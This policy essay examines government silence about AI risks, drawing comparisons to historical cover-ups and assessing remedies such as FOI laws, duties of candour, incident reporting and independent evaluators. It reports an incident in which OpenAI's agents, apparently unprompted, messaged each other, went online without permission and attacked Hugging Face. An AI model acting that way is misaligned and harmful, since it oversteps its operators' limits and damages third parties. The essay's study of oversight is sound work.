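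American officials also see AI as a race against another state. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026) quotes David Sacks making a similar argument against state AI laws. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a comparable fear in 1953, when a commissioner warned that one incident could end American bomb tests. Trump and Sacks were arguing against regulation, not against publishing test results, but an official who agrees with them has a reason to dislike results that might lead to regulation.

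Governments depend heavily on AI companies for information. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was briefed on what OpenAI had disclosed, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Ten days after the company's announcement, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were still asking OpenAI for their own briefing. The 737 MAX is a closer comparison than fallout, because the AEC took its own fallout readings, while Boeing apparently never told the FAA about its test pilot's slow reaction. If a company doesn't tell officials about a danger, they have nothing to disclose, although the public may later blame them for hiding it.

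A great deal of money is also at stake. Protect Democracy told the court that two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing share offerings that could be among the largest in history. AI shares then fell sharply in the autumn. The Nasdaq index lost 5.5% on 5 November, and an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Investors were mostly worried about financing, returns on AI spending and possible delays to data centres. Officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing, months before the fall, so the fall cannot explain that decision. But they might reasonably fear that a bad test result would make such a fall worse.

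### What a company disclosed

In the 1950s, the public could get the AEC's fallout forecasts only from the AEC itself. AI companies and outside researchers, by contrast, publish much of what they find. The Hugging Face incident is the best example so far. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and going online without permission |
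| 5 July | OpenAI opened an investigation into a security problem on its own systems |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaked |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports |

OpenAI admitted responsibility one day after discovering it and published its full report 36 days later. The Windscale report stayed secret for 30 years.

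The disclosure was also extensive. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outside investigators' was 91, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it and saw more than a thousand unredacted records of what the agents had done.

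Wijk and colleagues mostly investigated one week in July. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident, and OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. Forlini points out that OpenAI's own report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

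The incident is weaker evidence of voluntary candour than it appears from the dates. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and might have traced it to OpenAI, much as Sweden traced the Chernobyl fallout to the Soviet Union. OpenAI also had a financial reason to look responsible because, according to Fortune (2026), its handling of the affair was likely to affect the price of its initial public offering. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". That motive does not make the report inaccurate, but a company might be less open about an incident that no outsider had noticed.

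OpenAI's handling of the signs that one of its teams saw in May looks more like neglect than silence. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the security problem in July did not know about the messages between agents or understand their significance. The results of Britain's cladding tests also failed to reach the people who needed them.

No federal law required OpenAI to publish anything. Axios reported that Congress had not defined an AI incident or decided who should investigate one, and that state laws did not cover what had happened at Hugging Face. So another company could legally have said much less.

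The disclosure also had a political effect that an official protecting the industry might fear. Within two days, members of Congress had proposed bills to let the government shut down dangerous models and to require independent security audits, Reuters reported. But Trump said of AI companies, "I don't want to restrict them from doing great work here," according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*.

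### Forecasts instead of victims

Many of the most serious warnings about AI are forecasts. In Minamata, officials could count patients, and in Nevada they could read a Geiger counter. Nobody can directly measure the chance that AI systems will escape human control, and experts disagree widely about it.

Some of the earlier silences also concerned forecasts. The FAA estimated how many 737 MAX aircraft would crash, and the Tokyo Electric Power Company calculated the height of a possible tsunami. These cases are better guides to AI than Minamata, but still imperfect. The FAA could reason from a known fault and a crash. A forecast that AI will escape control relies much more on judgement, so an official could sincerely think it too weak to publish.

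That is a reason to publish the forecast with its uncertainty, as UK AISI did in its November letter. If officials say nothing and the forecast comes true, people will ask why they kept it to themselves.

Some AI risks have already materialized. The Hugging Face incident showed that AI agents can attack another company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, but nobody has reported any injuries, so the harm was much smaller than in most of the earlier cases.

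### Can anyone hide a risk that is already in the news?

People have heard a great deal about the dangers of AI. In September 2026, 73% of American adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Governments may therefore seem to have nothing left to hide.

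This is a good objection to the idea that officials could hide the whole subject, but they can still hide particular facts. In 1959, the people of Minamata could read that researchers blamed mercury, but the factory kept running for years while the government withheld its confirmation. An AI user may likewise know that models can be dangerous without knowing that the government has found a serious weakness in the one they use at work.

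The objection is stronger on how long such a silence could last. The American government's early access to a model lasts 30 days at most. Once the model is on sale, researchers around the world can test it too, and they would probably find an obvious weakness within months. They are less likely to find one that only people with secret knowledge of weapons would recognise. They also cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

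### Officials who doubt the danger

In November 2025, Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on research by the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion spent on studying or reducing catastrophic AI risk to a small group of donors. Sacks also cited a survey in which 83% of people in China, but 39% in the United States, thought AI did more good than harm.

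Neither figure shows that the spending changed anyone's mind. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the donors' movement, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns. Polls give him some support. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 84% of registered voters called AI a threat to American workers, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of adults were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Sacks himself said at Davos that optimism about AI was lower across Western countries, which is hard to attribute to a few mostly American donors.

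Sacks may well have been sincere, since he made the same case publicly for months. That would answer a charge of lying, but sincere officials can still leave out important information. British officials sincerely thought beef was safe, yet they omitted the warning that the consequences would be "extremely serious" if they were wrong. Officials who think AI is safer than critics claim should also want to publish test results, because the results might prove them right.

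### Results that could help an attacker

According to Catenaa, the administration argues for keeping some findings private because publishing them could expose sensitive information about frontier AI systems. This is the best argument for withholding parts of a test, since even revealing that one model is unusually weak could attract attackers to it.

Flaws in AI models are often harder to repair than flaws in other software, because a repair may block one method of bypassing a safeguard but leave many similar methods available. Officials may therefore need to keep some of these methods secret for a long time. They could still publish a model's overall score and whether the company has reduced the danger.

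The argument also fits poorly with CAISI's decision to publish its criticisms of DeepSeek's models. Nobody can recall those models once people have downloaded them, whereas a company that runs its model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards for every user at once. If CAISI wanted to avoid helping attackers, it had more reason to be careful about DeepSeek's models than about most American ones.

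### Cases that ended badly

People mostly investigate silences that ended in disaster, so the earlier cases cannot show how likely AI is to cause one. Some warnings about AI have turned out to be exaggerated. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote text, because it feared misuse. It released the full version that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Treating every AI warning as another Minamata would have been a mistake in that case, though today's models can do far more than GPT-2.

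Predictions about AI can partly avoid the bias in the historical record if they are written down now, before anyone knows whether official silence about its risks will end in disaster.

### Do people trust governments to handle AI?

Most Americans do not. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively" and in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The table shows the percentage who answered "not too much" or none, with each party including people who lean towards it. It is based on Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

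| Group | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 62% | 67% | 59% | 59% |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% | 59% | 65% |

After Trump replaced Biden, Republicans became more likely than Democrats to trust the government to regulate AI, so many people were probably judging the president rather than the government's record on AI. In March 2025, another Pew survey found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, according to The Next Web (2026). The shift had therefore happened more than a year before officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing.

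Later polls asked different questions, so they cannot show whether the halt reduced trust.

- Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adult citizens in February and March about the regulation of AI, and 65% said the government had done "too little". This included 53% of Republicans.
- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September survey of 2,140 adults in which 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. When asked which party would do a better job, 39% trusted neither.
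- In October, 57% of registered voters told Reuters/Ipsos that the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress, International Business Times reported.

None of these polls asked whether people thought the government was hiding what it knew. A person can think officials are incompetent but honest, or the reverse. Trust in official information is also falling for other reasons. USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026) reports that the share of people who trusted information from federal agencies a great deal or quite a bit fell from 18% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. Any attempt to measure the damage from official silence about AI will have to separate that damage from this decline.

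British polling deals more directly with the conflict between the government's roles as promoter and regulator. TechRound reports that 84% of respondents in an Ada Lovelace Institute poll feared the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when making AI rules. The true level of suspicion could be lower, because the institute campaigns for stricter rules and asking people about a fear may encourage them to express it.

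Across 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China (Stanford HAI, 2026).

### How do people react to warnings about AI?

The most relevant experiments are in Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three online studies. Some headlines described AI as a catastrophic risk, while others described its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, people remained more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

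Officials therefore have little reason to fear that a warning about catastrophe will distract people from more ordinary problems. But the experiments measured opinions shortly after people read a few headlines. They did not test official warnings, trust in government or what people did afterwards.

The summer and autumn of 2026 were a rough test outside the laboratory. The public heard about the Hugging Face attack and AI company leaders' calls for a slowdown. Yet in late September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac University Poll described as little changed since March. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported growing worry that month. But Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that the share with an unfavourable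 view of AI fell from 51% to 45% between September and early October, and that more than 46% of Americans used it weekly.

These polls differ on whether the warnings made people more worried, but none suggests panic. People also have fewer ways to panic about AI than about a reactor accident, since they cannot flee from AI. The more likely harm is that people would refuse a useful product, such as an AI system that helps doctors find cancers, because of a warning about something else.

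### What the earlier cases predict

If the earlier cases are a good guide to AI, the predictions in this table should mostly come true. The dates and percentages are judgements, chosen so that each prediction can be proved wrong.

| Pattern in the earlier cases | Prediction for AI | False if |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies close to an industry publish little bad news about it | By the end of 2027, CAISSI will not have published a full report of a serious weakness in a leading American company's newest model | It publishes one |
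| Outsiders usually expose a silence | The first public evidence of a serious finding that the US government withheld will come from a company, court, leak or outside tester | The government volunteers it first |
| Trust falls most in the body responsible | Within a year of that exposure, confidence in the government to regulate AI will fall at least five points more than confidence in AI companies, among supporters of the president's party | The gap is smaller |
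| Discovery affects the kind of reform | If Congress passes a law in response, it will make the testers more independent or require them to publish | The law only adds more tests |
| Clear warnings rarely cause panic | By the end of May 2027, six months after UK AISI's letter, the share of British adults who use AI weekly will have fallen by less than five points | It falls by five or more |

The first prediction could come true simply because CAISI finds nothing serious, but that seems unlikely because UK AISI keeps finding vulnerabilities in the same companies' models. The prediction about trust covers only the president's supporters because his opponents already have so little confidence that it may not fall much further. It is also the least certain of the five predictions, because the revelations after Fukushima did not change trust in most of the Japanese organisations surveyed.

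Outsiders can check what officials say about AI more quickly than they could in the earlier cases. If that difference matters, a serious weakness that the government finds in a publicly available model should become public within two years, even if officials say nothing. A document showing that officials had hidden such a weakness for longer would suggest that outside testing protects the public less than it seems to.

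## What makes it harder for governments to stay silent?

Outside researchers can find a weakness in an AI model only once they can use the model. Other tools against official silence can work before then, or can uncover information that only a government holds. Each would have ended only some of the past silences.

### Publishing automatically

Until about 2012, local officials in China collected air pollution readings and reported them to Beijing, although bad readings could hurt their careers. The central government then began installing automatic monitors that sent readings directly to Beijing and the public.

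Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used cities' switch to automated air pollution monitors to estimate how much pollution had gone unreported. Cities switched on different days, so the economists made 654 comparisons of readings just before and just after the switch. Actual pollution would not be expected to jump on exactly those days, yet reported levels of PM10 (particles small enough to inhale) rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

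The American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Featured Chart* shows that reported pollution rose by 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre on average. It rose in more than 70% of cities, though the increase was statistically significant in only 33 cities. An earlier version of the paper by Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer and more polluted cities. Poorer cities probably also had worse equipment, so some of the rise may be due to better instruments rather than the end of falsification.

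People used the new information to protect themselves. Greenstone and colleagues found that online searches for face masks and air filters increased. In *From Fog to Smog*, Barwick, Li and colleagues (2024) found that people avoided outdoor pollution more and spent more on protection, which reduced deaths from pollution. They conservatively estimated that the health benefits of monitoring pollution and publishing the data were at least ten times the cost. Barwick and colleagues explain that before the programme, government agencies and the media had often described smog as fog.

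Public radiation monitors would have exposed the Chernobyl fallout within hours. The European Union now runs a website that shows readings from thousands of stations across the continent in near real time. But finding radioactive iodine in Utah's milk would have required testing the milk, and monitors could not have revealed the fault in Chernobyl's control rods.

Officials can interfere with automatic monitors. In 2016, environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into their monitors' air inlets, and a court later convicted them. A government can also stop publishing its data. In March 2025, the US State Department stopped sharing air quality readings from its embassies, citing its budget. Readings from its Beijing monitor had been contradicting Chinese officials' claims since 2008.

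Measuring the danger of an AI model requires human judgement, because someone has to choose the tests, decide how hard to push the model and interpret what it does. A law could still make publication automatic by requiring a test centre to release a model's overall scores on a fixed date unless a named official signs a reason for delay. The centre could keep the methods for getting past safeguards secret, and the public would at least know that it had a result.

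### Giving someone else the right to publish

Ministers have less control over a body that has its own legal right to publish. Britain's Food Standards Agency has this right, and so does the Climate Change Committee, which reports to Parliament every year on whether the government is meeting its climate targets. Ministers must reply to the committee's reports. UK AISI has no comparable right.

A right to publish might have ended the first silence about mad cow disease. In early 1987, the ministry's laboratory restricted what its staff could tell outsiders, while an independent laboratory could have warned vets. But governments still fund independent bodies, choose their leaders and decide what they cover. An agency with the right to publish can also decide not to, particularly if it needs the goodwill of the companies whose products it tests.

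Auditors who work for a legislature are further from ministers' control. Britain's National Audit Office has a legal right to see the papers of the departments it audits. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office could publish a report on AI in November 2026 while CAISI's reviews remained unpublished. An auditor who asked what the British government had learned from the cladding tests it paid for might have found the results years before the Grenfell fire.

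However, auditors mostly examine spending and management, usually after decisions have been made. Governments can also deny them access to records. In 2002, a federal judge dismissed the Government Accountability Office's lawsuit seeking the records of an energy task force led by Vice-President Dick Cheney.

### Asking for the documents

Freedom of information laws let anyone ask a public body for its records. In Britain and the United States, the body normally has 20 working days to reply and must release the records unless an exemption applies. The exemptions cover much of what a government might want to hide about a dangerous technology, including military secrets, companies' confidential information and officials' advice to each other.

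Britain's freedom of information law came into force in 2005. If it had existed in 1957, somebody could have requested the Windscale report, but Macmillan could have argued that releasing it would damage relations with the United States, which is also grounds for refusal. Once the law was in force, anyone could have requested the results of the cladding tests, but few people knew the tests existed, so the government would not have needed grounds for refusal to keep them secret.

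The public can learn something even when a government refuses to release records. Protect Democracy's lawsuit forced the US government to list the 30 records it was withholding, so outsiders now know that officials' silence isn't simply due to a lack of records. American agencies can sometimes avoid even this disclosure by refusing to confirm or deny that a record exists, which courts have allowed since the 1970s.

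Delays in answering freedom of information requests are a bigger problem for AI than for most subjects. Protect Democracy waited 12 weeks to have its request refused, and challenging a refusal in court can take years. At the pace UK AISI has reported, the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete would grow about 28-fold in two years, so a test result released after two years would describe models that hardly anyone still used. Freedom of information requests are therefore much more useful for establishing what officials knew than for warning people in time.

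### A duty of candour

In 1989, a crush at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield killed 97 Liverpool supporters. The police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, would give British officials a duty of candour and make it a crime for them to mislead the public in serious cases. Andy Burnham introduced an early version as an MP, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2017 election.

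The House of Commons approved the current bill unanimously on 14 July 2026. Lawless (2026), *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, expected it to become law within weeks. But the House of Lords did not hold its main opening debate until 1 September, the date of a speech in Alton (2026), *The Hillsborough Bill*. UK Parliament's page *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, last updated on 26 November, lists the bill as still in the Lords.

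The duty would apply when officials deal with public inquiries, inquests and certain other investigations. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), officials with relevant information must tell the investigation without waiting to be asked. Once directed to help, they must hand over what they have, point out what matters most and correct any errors. Anyone who fails to comply, intending to obstruct the investigation, could go to prison for up to two years. The duty could also cover private companies that were responsible for safety in the incident or provided a service to the public body involved.

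In 2013, four years before the Grenfell fire, a coroner held inquests into the six deaths at Lakanal House. The duty of candour would probably have required the department in charge of building regulations to mention its 2001 cladding tests. But the Grenfell inquiry concluded that the department had forgotten the tests, so officials could not have volunteered them, and the duty does not require officials to search their files on the off chance of finding something relevant.

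Outside an investigation, the duty is much weaker. Every public authority would need a code of conduct under which staff are expected to be candid and face disciplinary action if they are not. So the bill would not make UK AISI publish a worrying test result unless its code required this. Ministers also usually decide whether to hold an inquiry. The government plans to extend the duty to investigations of police misconduct, serious healthcare incidents and serious health and safety failures, according to Vaz, in *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*, but AI incidents are not on that list.

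### The offence of misleading the public

The bill's new offence would apply at any time. A prosecutor would have to show that an official meant to mislead the public, or was reckless about doing so, and knew or should have known that the conduct was seriously improper. The conduct must also have involved significant or repeated dishonesty about something of real public concern, caused harm or been capable of causing it, and fallen far short of how the official should have behaved. The maximum sentence would be two years.

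An official could commit the offence by staying silent, because an omission can count. The Ministry of Justice gives the example of a department covering up the harmful consequences of a policy. But the offence requires dishonesty, which would exclude most of the British cases, including the sincere reassurances about beef. Officials who wanted to avoid "setting the hares running" after Lakanal House would be at greater risk of prosecution, though a jury would have to decide whether their silence was dishonest or only timid.

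The ministry also says that a minister's unprepared remark in an interview should count for less than a formal statement from a department. The bill excludes MPs and peers from the offence, and Parallel Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026) records a February debate in the Lords about that exclusion.

### The dispute over spies

A disagreement about the intelligence services caused most of the delay in the Commons, according to *Duty of candour* (Markson, 2026). Ministers had always said that the law would cover the services but would have to work differently for them, to protect national security, according to a debate published by Westminster Brief. In January 2026, the government postponed a vote because Labour MPs thought the proposed rules for MI5 and MI6 were too weak, Sky News reported.

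TheyWorkForYou's *Schedule 1* (2025) quotes a lawyer for families of people killed in the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing as saying that MI5 had given the public inquiry a false account of what it knew. The inquiry's chair had found the account incorrect.

Under the compromise of July 2026, an intelligence officer with secret information gives it to the head of the service, who must pass it to the investigation. The head can withhold it while asking for restrictions on disclosure or for a different kind of inquiry that can handle secrets. This protects secrets reasonably well, but it relies on someone whose reputation may be at stake. The offence of misleading the public also has a defence for anything the intelligence services need to do to carry out their work properly.

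These rules could matter for AI because UK AISI may hold information from the intelligence services. If an inquiry needed that information, the institute would have to tell the service concerned, and that service would then deal with the inquiry.

### Reporting AI incidents and protecting whistleblowers

Officials can disclose only what they know, and AI companies usually know first. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act require the largest developers to report certain incidents to officials. Much less of this information goes to the public.

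| Law | What officials receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Reports of critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | Each company's safety plan, a report on each new model and, from 2027, an annual summary of incidents without company names |
| RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Each company's safety plan and an annual report from a new state office |
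| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Full safety reports, and incident reports within two to 15 days depending on the harm | Summaries of the safety reports, where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks |

These laws would have helped most in a case like the 737 MAX, where the company knew more than the regulator. But they also give officials more information to withhold. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so the state could learn of a serious problem with a popular model without publicly identifying it.

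Some important incidents fall outside the definitions. Under SB 53, a company that loses control of a model generally has to report it only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, which helps explain why, according to Axios, state laws did not cover it. Europe's code of practice is broader and asks companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

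Whistleblowers can fill some of these gaps. At Minamata, the factory doctor Hajime Hosokawa knew in 1959 that the factory's waste had given a cat the disease, but he did not testify about it until 1970. SB 53 gives special protection to employees who warn their managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks, and it does not cover going to the press. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own. Since August 2026, a European directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and it allows them to go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

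None of these state laws protects the staff of a federal test centre. American civil servants have a separate right to reveal "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but they can report classified information only through official channels. An employee of the American test centre who found a serious weakness could therefore tell an inspector general but might commit a crime by telling a newspaper.

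The federal government may also try to remove the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a bill to override them. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and Congress does not appear to have passed such a bill by early December 2026.

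### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator with good access can tell the public about a danger even if the government does not. That depends on the evaluator's right to publish, which companies have only recently begun to strengthen.

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. But when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR (2026) said it had not changed its conclusions at OpenAI's request, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

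In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

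METR has already used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning about AI automating research.

The public cannot fully check who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other companies develop AI faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the removal, and explain whether the missing evidence mattered. Readers therefore know roughly how important the missing evidence is, which is much better than an unexplained gap.

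An evaluator like this inside Boeing might have seen the test pilot's 2012 result and told the public. But AI companies' arrangements with evaluators are mostly voluntary. Although companies including Anthropic have signed a White House accord that promises outside evaluation, a company could still end an evaluator's access after an unwelcome report. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it free access to their models. Its work would be much harder without their cooperation.

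### Testing in another country

A government that wants to keep quiet has no authority over foreign test centres. Sweden exposed the Chernobyl accident because Swedish instruments were outside Soviet control, and UK AISI can publish test results for an AI model when its American counterpart cannot. If a model is on sale or free to download, a foreign centre can test it without asking the company for special access.

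Testing a model before its release is harder, because the centre needs permission from the company and perhaps from the company's government. Another order like the one that cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's models in June 2026 could shut out foreign testers when their results mattered most.

A foreign government may also keep quiet to protect an alliance, as Macmillan did over Windscale. A British prime minister who wants early access to American AI would have a similar reason to withhold embarrassing test results. Countries that depend less on American companies risk less by publishing, but they may also have less access to the AI and fewer experts.
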